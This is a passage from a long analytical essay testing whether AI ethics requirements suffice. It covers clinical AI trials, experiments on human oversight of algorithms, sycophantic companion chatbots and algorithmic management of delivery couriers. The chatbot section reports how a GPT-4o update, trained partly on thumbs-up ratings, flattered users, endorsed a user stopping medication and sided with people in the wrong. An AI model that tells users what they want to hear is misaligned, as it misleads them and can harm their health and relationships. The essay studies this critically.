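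The defence is weaker for what happens after the result. In the 2022 trial, the model was accurate in ordinary clinics and specialists checked every image, so it was robust by any normal standard. Yet a referred patient might still have no specialist free to treat her. Widening robustness to include enough eye surgeons and transport to the hospital would bring the requirement closer to guaranteeing a good outcome, but Google could not then say whether its model met the requirement without knowing how much Thailand would spend on health care.

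In the Kenyan trial, AI Consult came close to meeting the whole list of requirements. Officers made the final decisions, Penda removed patients' identities before the model processed their notes, patients in the trial knew that an AI tool would assist, and an independent board monitored safety. The effect did not vary detectably by age or sex. The trial still found no significant improvement in patients' health. It also found no sign of harm and could not rule out a modest benefit, so it is not a clear counterexample to the claim that the requirements are sufficient. It does count against the weaker assumption that a well-built tool that improves clinicians' decisions will also measurably improve their patients' health.

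Whether a system fits its setting therefore falls partly under one of the seven requirements and is partly a further condition, and different parties have to make it fit. Google can train its model on darker photographs, a clinic can buy a better lamp, and Penda could coach its officers. But only a government can do much about the shortage of retinal specialists, with one for every 22,500 patients.

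## Human oversight: what experiments show about the people in the loop

In the Nairobi clinics, software checked people's decisions, but human oversight usually means that a person checks the software. Lawmakers have relied heavily on this safeguard, and researchers have run many experiments to test whether people can do it effectively.

### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act legally requires human oversight of high-risk systems, including models that score loan applicants. According to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Oversight should prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after the provider has met the other requirements for such systems. The provider can build oversight measures into the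 system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both.

The overseers must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it goes wrong
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

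For remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, the law also requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before the deployer acts on it. It allows exceptions for police, migration, border and asylum authorities.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act mostly concerns what overseers are able to do. A loan officer can be well aware of automation bias and still accept an inaccurate score. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them, but neither article specifies what share of the system's mistakes overseers must catch.

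### Green's objection

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks rules requiring human oversight assume an ability that people don't have. Green (2021) reviewed 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals from around the world in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by a machine, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven, including the EU group's guidelines, called for "meaningful" human involvement.

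An agency can evade a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone click "approve". Exercising discretion means more than clicking a button, but people often do it badly. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

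"Meaningful" oversight usually means that the overseer can disagree with the algorithm, understands it and weighs other information too. Judges can already disagree with algorithms, explanations sometimes make people trust wrong advice more, and training reduces automation bias without eliminating it. Green also sees a contradiction in an agency adopting an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff, then asking the same staff to find its mistakes, which is harder than making the prediction themselves.

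Green's second objection is that the promise of oversight makes bad systems acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, when sentencing, provided they used their own discretion. It upheld the sentence under appeal because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But Green points out that there is no reason to use the scores if they may not change any sentence.

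Oversight can also shift the blame onto the people who use a system. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the software blamed its users. The police chief later blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the companies more responsible than the detectives, because they chose to put such a system into use.

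### Professionals with a biased adviser

In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni et al., 2025), the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination. First, 528 people in Italy and Germany did sums for five minutes and played a game in which they received a loan and chose how much to repay. The researchers used the results to train models that predicted who would do well. A "generic" model used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans, while a "fair" model left both out.

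Next, 1,411 recruiters and bankers each chose between 12 pairs of these applicants. Of these professionals, 477 used the generic AI, 474 used the fair one and 460 had no AI. They earned more if an applicant they had chosen did well. Those with an AI saw how each characteristic affected an applicant's grade, and the researchers told them whether relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Without AI, the professionals tended to favour women and Germans. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared. With the generic AI, which was discriminatory, they favoured men instead and discriminated more against Italians. They were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one.

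They did not follow either very closely. Even when an AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose the higher-rated applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper on the same experiment, concludes that the problem was algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. The advice still influenced enough choices to change who got the jobs and loans.

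| | No AI | Generic AI | Fair AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bankers: average repayment on a loan of 100 | 109 | 110 | 107 |
| The same, if they had always followed the AI | – | 120 | 115 |
| Recruiters: average sums completed by the person hired | 59 | 60 | 60 |
| The same, if they had always followed the AI | – | 65 | 61 |

So the overseers lost most of the benefit of the generic AI's accuracy and still failed to stop its discrimination. Professionals who had said beforehand that they preferred women or Italians chose them more often, and neither AI weakened this tendency. German professionals remained biased against Italians even with the fair AI.

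Some of these results are less certain than others. The AI's grades for nationality clearly influenced choices, but its grades for gender did so only marginally. The models also graded people from their own training data, which probably exaggerates how much the professionals would have gained by following the advice. The professionals had no information about the applicants that the models lacked, whereas a real loan officer might know that an applicant's income fell because she was ill for three months.

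### When a person improves on the machine

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and the AI performed separately and together. The results are in Hedges' g, which expresses a difference in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

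| Comparison | Effect (g) |
|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 |
| People with AI, against whichever was better alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

AI helped people on average, but a person working with AI usually did worse than the better of the two working alone. Results varied widely between experiments. Showing people the AI's explanations or confidence levels made no significant difference.

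Oversight rules add a person to an AI system, so the important comparison is between the two together and the AI alone. In one set of experiments, the AI was right 73% of the time at each of two tasks. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, four percentage points below the AI alone. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, 17 points above the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves.

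A little algebra shows why an accurate system is hard to oversee. Suppose a system makes yes-or-no decisions and gets a share *a* of them right. The overseer reverses a share *c* of its wrong decisions and a share *d* of its right ones. The final accuracy is

a(1 − d) + (1 − a)c

which is higher than *a* only if

c/d > a/(1 − a)

If a system is right 90% of the time, human oversight reduces errors only if the overseer is more than nine times as likely to reverse a wrong decision as a right one. Such a system gets 100 of every 1,000 loan decisions wrong. An officer who reverses half of those and 10% of the 900 correct ones fixes 50 mistakes but makes 90 new ones. If the system is right 99% of the time, the overseer must be more than 99 times as likely to reverse a wrong decision as a right one.

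If a wrongful refusal does far more harm than a wrongful approval, though, an officer who only reverses refusals can leave applicants better off even while making the bank's decisions less accurate.

In these experiments, adding a person did harm at tasks where the machine was better than the person. AI models have improved greatly since the last of the experiments, so the machine is now better at more tasks. The 2026 trial in Nairobi used an older model, but its results point the same way, since officers often ignored all or part of the model's sound advice without good reason.

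### Why overseers miss mistakes

Automation bias leads people to follow wrong advice and to overlook problems that the machine has not flagged. This bias predates modern AI. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts a 1999 experiment in which flight crews followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves and cross-checked less when the automation was present. In a 2020 study, dermatologists became less accurate when an AI showed them a wrong answer.

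The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra work, or if they had a favourable opinion of AI. In an office, extra work on one case also leaves less time for the others. For example, a loan officer with 300 files to review in an eight-hour day has 96 seconds for each, and agreeing with the AI's score is the quickest way to get through them.

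These findings and the Joint Research Centre's, in which people mostly ignored the advice, can both be true because people defer in some settings and resist in others. Either habit is harmful if it has little to do with whether the machine is right. Some overseers accept advice mainly when it suits them. The generic AI's preference for men influenced male professionals more than female ones. The evidence on nationality is less clear, since one passage of the full report describes a larger effect on Germans and another describes a larger effect on Italians.

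Authority is harder to measure than time. The 13 professionals interviewed after the experiment generally saw themselves as representing their employer and put the company's interests above their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and feedback on whether their decisions had been right. Professionals who never learn what happened to the people they turned down cannot tell whether their overrides help.

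### Whether overseers lose their skill

An overseer has to be able to spot what an AI system misses, and she may lose that ability if the system does most of the searching. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics who were looking for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. From late 2021, the doctors used AI to help find adenomas on some days but not on others.

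The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and after its introduction. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a drop of six percentage points, with a plausible range from 1.6 to 10.5. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed, so the doctors may have been missing mainly the less dangerous growths.

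The doctors had not been randomly assigned to become used to AI, and three months is a short time. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, lists seasonal effects, a change in the patients and other trends as possible explanations. It found no other study with direct evidence that AI had eroded clinicians' skills.

A Norwegian trial has since found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. They measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

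| | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After the researchers adjusted for differences between the patients, neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than at the start. Some of the inexperienced doctors did few examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest change.

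The two studies may not conflict. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once the AI is gone. That would be reassuring for a hospital whose system breaks down for a month, but less so for oversight, because the doctors would be at their weakest while they were regularly using the AI and supposed to be checking it.

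### Designs that help, and a burden of proof

Oversight sometimes works. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, an algorithm scores reports of child neglect and abuse by the likelihood that the child will be removed from home. Green acknowledges an evaluation that found county staff were able to override many of the algorithm's errors.

People also rely less on wrong advice if they have to make their own decision before seeing the machine's. According to the research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the output is easier than doing the task alone. If a model flags a benefit form because the monthly incomes don't add up to the annual total, an official can do the addition, but she has little to check if the model lists the weights behind a score of 0.61. Giving the machine only the parts of a task that it does better than people is promising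 but has hardly been tested, as only three of the experiments in the 2024 review tried it.

Because oversight has rarely worked, Green wants to reverse the burden of proof. An agency would have to explain in writing why an algorithm is appropriate before using it in high-stakes decisions. Some uses would be prohibited however accurate the algorithm was. For the rest, the algorithm's role would depend on how trustworthy it is and how much discretion the decision needs. A well-tested algorithm could make routine decisions largely by itself, while an unreliable one would have no part in decisions that require judgement. In intermediate cases, people would decide, and the algorithm would assist them only if tests showed that it improved their decisions.

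The agency would run those tests before adopting the system, first with lay people and then with practitioners, and would keep monitoring the results because behaviour changes. In Kentucky, judges first adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations, then gradually returned to their earlier habits. The public or an elected body would have to approve the agency's report before anyone used the algorithm. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has such a procedure for surveillance technology, in which the city council decides.

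The proposal is slower and more expensive than assigning an employee to check the output, and voters can approve an unjust system. It also favours the status quo because it assumes, without requiring evidence, that unaided officials decide well. Amsterdam's test of its caseworkers showed that this assumption can be badly wrong. A fairer version would measure the official, the algorithm and the two together, as the experiments in the 2024 review did, and adopt whichever treats people best.

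### Insufficient, or met only on paper?

In some of these failures, oversight exists only on paper, as when an official has 96 seconds per file. But the recruiters and bankers had most of what Article 14 requires, and their decisions were still discriminatory. They were free to choose either applicant, could see what lay behind each grade, had heard that the generic AI might lead them to discriminate, and often went against its advice.

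The word "effectively" in the law should be read as requiring overseers to have shown in tests that they catch a good share of the system's mistakes without introducing too many of their own. A regulator could check that in advance. On this reading, most deployers probably do not meet the requirement today, because few have run the tests. A defender of the law could reply that only oversight that prevents the harm counts as effective, but that would make the requirement sufficient by definition.

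The experiment with the generic AI tests one requirement while another, fairness, is unmet. The experiment with the fair AI comes closer to testing several requirements at once. That AI did not use gender or nationality, it explained its grades, and a person made every decision, yet German professionals still discriminated against Italians. Because the model itself was fair, an auditor who tested only the model would have missed the discrimination.

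The EU group's idea of oversight also includes a human in command, who can switch the AI off for good. Nobody in these experiments had that power, but Amsterdam's alderman used it to shut down Smart Check, even though employees were already reviewing every one of its flags.

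## Companion chatbots: pleasing users without serving them

Unlike a welfare or loan applicant, someone who confides in a chatbot chooses the product, can stop using it whenever she wants, and usually likes it. People talk to companion chatbots for company or emotional support. Companies market some chatbots for this purpose, such as Replika and Character.AI, and people also use general-purpose ones like OpenAI's ChatGPT this way. According to a legislative analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243* (2025), Character.AI had more than 20 million users in mid-2025, who spent an average of around two hours a day on it.

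Such popularity shows that users approve of a product, but they may approve of one that does not serve their interests. A user's approval is what she thinks of a reply when she reads it, or shows by coming back for more. Her interests are whatever makes her life go better, and she may find out much later that a reply she liked did her no good.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) admits that besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. When one user wrote that they had stopped taking medication and begun a spiritual awakening, ChatGPT replied, "I am so proud of you." OpenAI changed the model's standing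 instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

The company traced the problem to training. After a model has learned from text, OpenAI has it write replies, scores them with several reward signals, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks this and other changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

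In a made-up example, a candid reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on expected thumbs-up, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the thumbs-up signal has weight *w* and the primary signal 1 − *w*, the candid reply totals 0.8 − 0.3*w* and the flattering one 0.6 + 0.3*w*. The flattering reply scores higher when *w* exceeds one third, so training can produce a flattering chatbot even if nobody at the company wants one.

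Before OpenAI released the update, its automated tests of the model's behaviour looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. But none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage it. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their unease against the users' approval and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

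It then promised to let concerns about a model's personality, honesty or reliability block a release, even when its metrics look good. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, let volunteers try some models early, and announce small updates along with their known limitations. The company had not focused much on people who ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, and said it would now treat such use as part of its safety work.

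As with Amsterdam's Smart Check, the developer of the update took many of the recommended steps and the system still did not behave as intended. The technical robustness requirement covers this kind of failure. The requirements are harder to apply to a chatbot that works as intended and that people like because it flatters them.

### Preferring the advice that flatters

The best evidence that people like such a chatbot comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026). The researchers first measured how often 11 AI models take the user's side. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on whether the writer was in the wrong. Readers had voted against the writer in all of these posts, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of them on average. The models also endorsed 47%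 of the statements in a separate set describing harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature. One of the models was GPT-4o, and newer models may behave differently.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four quarrels in which readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their actions. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The sycophantic chatbot in that experiment endorsed people's actions about as often as leading commercial models do. Participants rated themselves on seven-point scales.

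| Experiment | Participants | Effect of sycophancy on feeling in the right | Effect on willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined quarrel, advice labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

When participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 75% of those who had received critical advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received sycophantic advice. Yet people rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher for quality and trusted their source more. In the live chat, they were also 13% more willing to return with similar questions.

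Whether the sycophantic advice served participants worse depends on who was right in each quarrel. The imagined quarrels at least had a public verdict, but nobody checked who was right in the real ones. If a woman's partner has been bullying her, a chatbot that talks her into apologising does more damage than one that takes her side. The experiments also did not include neutral advice for comparison, so part of the effect may come from criticism making people doubt themselves. The word "dependence" in the title is too strong, since saying after one conversation that you would use a chatbot again does not show that you depend on it.

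The result still undermines approval as a measure of quality. Participants often described the sycophantic models as "objective", "fair" or "honest", which means many liked the advice because they mistook it for an independent opinion.

### Loneliness and dependence

Dependence takes longer to study. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week randomised trial that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran with 981 people. Participants used ChatGPT by text, with a neutral voice or with an engaging voice, and had personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations, with about 109 people in each of the nine combinations. A companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), lists the outcomes the researchers registered in advance: loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence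 and problematic use.

According to the revised version of October 2025, the assigned conditions, including an engaging voice and a personal topic, made no significant difference to outcomes such as loneliness and dependence. But participants who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, whichever version they had.

The first finding comes from random assignment, but the second is a correlation. Heavy use might make people lonely, lonely people might turn to the chatbot, or something else, such as losing a job, might cause both. The trial also cannot show whether having a chatbot is better than not having one, because every participant had one. Participants sent a little over ten messages a day on average, so the trial provides little evidence about people who spend two hours a day with a companion.

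Other studies suggest that loneliness is partly a cause of chatbot use. PsyPost, a psychology news site, reported on research in which students who turned to chatbots for support tended to do so when they already felt lonely or low. Frequent users did not necessarily become lonelier over time. *Chatbot Companionship* (2024), a study of people who regularly use companion chatbots, found no significant direct link between session length and loneliness. Heavier users had smaller social networks, but the study could not determine which came first. Problematic use was highest in two groups, which the researchers called "lonely moderate users" and "fulfilled dependent users". The second name suggests that someone can depend on a chatbot and be content with it.

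Some people probably benefit. PsyPost also covered a study which found that talking to Replika can relieve loneliness. A housebound widower who chats to an app every evening may be better off than with only the television, but a teenager may be worse off if the same app replaces her friends. Average results across users can hide both effects.

### What a flattering chatbot can comply with

Suppose a company sells a companion app that agrees with nearly everything its users say and sends them affectionate messages whenever they have been away for a day. Many users become attached to it and see less of their friends. The company can still meet many of the requirements on the EU group's list.

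A companion app can meet the privacy requirement by encrypting conversations, deleting them on request and never selling them. It can be secure, rarely break down and refer anyone in crisis to a helpline. It can flatter men and women equally, support 20 languages and work with a screen reader. A notice at the top of every chat can remind users that they are talking to software and link to an explanation of how the company trained it.

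The notice would probably not protect them. In the second experiment by Cheng and colleagues, participants who believed the advice came from an AI trusted it less than those who believed it came from a person, but sycophancy swayed their judgement just as much. The effect was also the same whether the tone was warm or neutral. Disclosure is still worth having, because people have a right to know what they are talking to, but it does not correct bad advice.

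Accountability is harder to judge. The company can keep records, hire an auditor and open a complaints desk. But redress depends on someone noticing the harm, and a user who thinks the app is her best friend sees nothing to complain about. The user's friend who never got an apology is also affected, and she may not know that an app was involved.

The other two requirements, if taken seriously, rule the app out. Human agency requires more than an off switch, since ALTAI also asks whether a system risks creating attachment, stimulating addictive behaviour or manipulating users, and what the organisation has done about it. Under societal well-being, the EU group's guidelines warned six years before the GPT-4o update that AI systems simulating social contact can erode people's social skills as well as improve them. They also called for careful monitoring of the effects.

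These two requirements are the easiest to meet on paper. A company can answer ALTAI's question about addiction by pointing to a pop-up that suggests a break. An auditor could test part of the agency requirement more strictly by giving the model a few thousand quarrels in which the user was clearly at fault and counting how often it sides with the user. The auditor could do this without tracking how users fare later, but measuring dependence requires following users for months and comparing them with similar people who don't have the app. A company that sells the app has little reason to pay for such a study.

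The app breaches two of the seven requirements, so it doesn't prove that the whole list is insufficient. It does show that meeting the other five is little evidence that a product is good for its users. The app could even pass as human-centred in the designers' sense, where the human is the user.

### The lawsuits and California's response

Adam Raine, a teenager in California, died by suicide in 2025 after confiding in ChatGPT. In an account published by Assemblymember Wicks's office (2026), state legislators say the chatbot presented itself as the only one who could understand his pain. His parents sued OpenAI that August, and other families have since brought similar cases. In one, a mother alleges that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death (CBS News, *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*).

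*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes a sharp rise in the number of cases in October 2026. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, after Florida did so in June. They accuse the company of claiming without good grounds that its products were safe, and of falsely presenting ChatGPT as "trustworthy and reliable". They cite some models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI was trying to manipulate users and make them dependent.

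On the same day, the advocacy group Tech Justice Law and its co-counsel filed four more suits for private individuals in San Francisco. One concerns the death of a 15-year-old, according to Tech Justice Law (2026). The group had already filed a dozen, many of which a California court is handling together. In mid-October all the new cases were at an early stage, and their claims were still allegations. The research can't settle them, because an experiment about apologising after a quarrel cannot show why a particular person died, and some of the hundreds of millions of users will have been suicidal before they opened the app. The conversations are more direct evidence of what the chatbot did, but they don't show what would have happened without it.

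California had already passed a law on companion chatbots, SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026. The text is in AGORA's *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)* (2025). The law covers any AI system that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over repeated conversations, with exceptions such as customer service bots. The operator must:

- tell users that the chatbot is not human, if a reasonable person could be misled
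- have a published protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and refer users who express such thoughts to a crisis service
- remind users it knows to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that they are talking to an AI
- take reasonable measures to keep sexually explicit material from minors.

Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

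An earlier version of the bill, as of July 2025, would have required operators to undergo regular independent audits and take reasonable steps to stop their chatbots from encouraging more use or giving rewards at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do. Trade associations for technology companies opposed the bill. The final law requires disclosure and protection in a crisis, which a flattering app can provide, but omits both the audits and the provision aimed most directly at dependence. Governor Gavin Newsom also vetoed AB 1064, a stricter bill on children's use of chatbots. He wanted to protect children without a measure that would "effectively ban the use of the technology altogether", as quoted in the California Legislature's later analysis, *AB 1064*.

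In September 2026 he signed a second law, SB 1119, named Adam's Law after Adam Raine. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that SB 1119 replaces SB 243's rules for minors. Most of the new duties start on 1 July 2027. Operators must find out each user's age or treat everyone as a child. If they admit children, they must assess the risks before releasing a new chatbot, undergo independent audits, and by default switch off the chatbot's lasting memory of past conversations. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the law also limits how long minors can chat. OpenAI supported the law.

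Adam's Law regulates how the product works as well as what the company discloses, so it comes much closer to the requirement on human agency. But once an operator has established that a user is an adult, it owes her only what SB 243 already required.

### May adults choose a flatterer?

One respectable reason for treating adults differently is that they are entitled to decide what is good for them. Nobody stops them from reading horoscopes or choosing friends who always agree with them. If a woman enjoys a chatbot that praises her poems, a regulator seems to have no business telling her that she would be better off with a critic. Somebody would also have to decide what her interests are. If OpenAI trained its models to put users' welfare above their wishes, a company in San Francisco would be setting standards of good living for people in every culture. In its first post on the episode, *Sycophancy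 in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI concedes that with 500 million weekly users "a single default can't capture every preference". Letting people choose among several personalities would respect these differences better than a single approved character.

This objection is convincing when the user knows what she is getting. The participants who called a sycophantic model "objective" had asked for an outside opinion and didn't realise they were getting their own back. A user who switches on a mode labelled "always takes my side" has made a choice, but a user who gets the same replies from a model she believes to be impartial has been misled, even if every sentence carries an AI label. Respect for autonomy therefore supports a rule against hidden sycophancy, but not a ban on companions that adults knowingly choose. It also doesn't settle what the user owes to other people, such as the friend waiting for an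 apology.

The choice is also not entirely the user's, because the company shapes the product she learns to like. Cheng and colleagues argue that developers have little incentive to curb sycophancy, since it encourages people to adopt a model and keep using it. Companies do have some reason to curb it, though. A subscriber who pays a fixed monthly fee costs the company more the longer she chats, and open flattery can become embarrassing, as OpenAI found when it withdrew the update within days. But before the release, OpenAI gave users' approval more weight than the testers' doubts. It might have kept a subtler version that users liked and journalists did not notice.

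Companies could reduce the conflict by asking a sample of users a month later whether the advice had helped, and giving that answer more weight in training than the immediate thumbs-up. This measure would be imperfect, since people who never apologised may still be sure they were right. A doctor whose patient wants an unnecessary antibiotic faces a similar conflict, but she has a professional duty to put the patient's interests first.

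## Delivery platforms: who decides how AI is used at work

A courier who deletes the app that manages her loses her income, unlike someone who deletes a chatbot. About 43 million people in the EU work through apps, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026). Many earn less than the minimum wage and have no sick pay. Platforms such as Uber, Deliveroo and Glovo rely on algorithmic management, in which software takes over managers' tasks, such as assigning, monitoring and evaluating work.

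### How the app manages a courier

Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 13 novembre 2024* (2024) describes one such system in detail. It is a decision by the Italian data protection authority against Foodinho, the company that runs Glovo's deliveries in Italy. Couriers booked their shifts on Mondays and Thursdays at 4 p.m., and those with a higher "excellence score" had priority. The score covered the last 28 days on which a courier had used the app, with recent days counting for more. It combined four measures, whose weights varied by city. In Florence they were:

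| Measure | Weight |
|---|---|
| Orders delivered | 45% |
| Customer ratings | 33% |
| Work in the busiest slots, usually weekend dinners | 17% |
| Turning up for booked shifts | 5% |

The software graded couriers against each other. For each measure,

score = 5 × (courier's result − lowest result in the city) / (highest result − lowest result)

If results ranged from 4 to 5, a courier with 4.2 scored 1 out of 5. If everyone improved by the same amount, nobody's score changed. A Florence courier who could never work weekend evenings missed out on as much as 0.85 of the 5 possible points (17%), however well she did during the week.

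During a shift, a second algorithm assigned orders based on each courier's vehicle, position and phone battery level, and on the distances involved. The software also blocked accounts automatically, for instance when a courier was carrying too much cash or had an expired document. In 2022, Foodinho had 36,545 active couriers and recorded 6,369 deactivations and 53,861 blocks, or about three blocks for every two couriers.

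Ride-hailing apps also automate pay and the matching of drivers with passengers. Uber's "upfront pricing" calculates what a trip will pay before the driver accepts it. Its "batched matching" pairs nearby drivers and passengers in groups.

### If the system were accurate, unbiased and explained

Suppose a delivery platform fixed every fault an auditor could find in its software, so that it never misread a document, treated men and women alike, and explained each decision in plain language. Couriers would benefit considerably, because they would no longer lose a day's pay to a mistaken block or miss shifts because of customers' prejudices. But there would be no more good shifts than before, so some couriers would still be at the bottom of the ranking, even though the platform would accurately explain why.

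Her pay might not change either. In a made-up example, better routing lets her make 2.5 deliveries an hour instead of 2.

| | Deliveries per hour | Fee per delivery | Hourly earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2 | €4.00 | €8.00 |
| Better routing, same fee | 2.5 | €4.00 | €10.00 |
| Better routing, lower fee | 2.5 | €3.20 | €8.00 |

In the last row, the platform keeps the whole gain or passes it on to customers, and she does more work for the same money. The routing is equally accurate in both cases. A more accurate system could even make her worse off if the platform used it to predict the lowest fee she would accept.

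The EU group's seven requirements do not cover how a company should divide the gains from an AI system. Under ALTAI, an organisation checks whether it has informed and consulted the affected workers and their representatives, but it can do both and still cut the fee it pays workers. The OECD calls for the benefits of AI to be shared broadly, but it addresses this principle to governments. A human-centred outcome therefore also requires a fair division of gains, at least where people depend on the system for their living.

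On the day she signs up, a courier may well be better off with the app than in the job she would otherwise have taken, and a platform could object that she still is. But if she has since bought a scooter and given up other work, a new algorithm should be compared with the old one. In the last row of the table, the change leaves her worse off, and she had no say in it.

### The two orders against Foodinho

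The Italian authority began its second investigation after a courier, Sebastian Galassi, died in a road accident while making a delivery in Florence in October 2022. An employee disabled his account by hand and had to select "other" as the reason because the list did not include death. The system then automatically sent him a deactivation notice. Foodinho called the message a human error and said that some standardisation was inevitable for a company that had signed up 120,857 couriers since 2016.

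Foodinho also claimed that people meaningfully supervised the software, and submitted an expert report to support this. The experts counted 198 manual changes to scores and shifts across Italy in seven days, which the authority considered far too few for a workforce of thousands. For deactivations, the experts had selected only records that named a human operator, so they could not have found any made by software alone.

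Couriers had little chance of correcting mistakes themselves. They could dispute a customer's rating, but the app did not show which order the rating was for. Italian law requires that turning down orders not reduce a courier's chances of work, and Foodinho said that it did not. But Foodinho taught staff in its training slides that couriers who turned down every order in a slot lost their guaranteed booking for that slot.

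The authority fined Foodinho €5 million and banned its use of facial recognition, which the company had said deterred gangmasters who exploit workers through other people's accounts. It also ordered Foodinho to let couriers reach a person and contest automated decisions, to train staff to overrule the software, to check its accuracy regularly, and to stop penalising refusals.

Much of this repeated a 2021 order. Garante Privacy's *Abstract of Italian SA's order as issued against Foodinho S.r.l* describes that earlier order, which fined the company €2.6 million and already required human intervention and accuracy checks. Three years later the authority found that Foodinho had not significantly changed how it handled couriers' data. The company then obtained 90 more days to comply with the new order, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre.

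Foodinho breached most of the seven requirements, so its case cannot show that meeting them is insufficient. But the regulator's orders indicate what compliance would change. Most concern how the company makes decisions, though the ban on penalising refusals also lets a courier turn down a badly paid delivery without losing her next shift. None of the orders affects the fee for a delivery or the number of couriers competing for a shift.

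### The Uber and Ola rulings

On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided three cases that drivers had brought against Uber and its rival Ola. The drivers relied on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people access to their data and restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect them.

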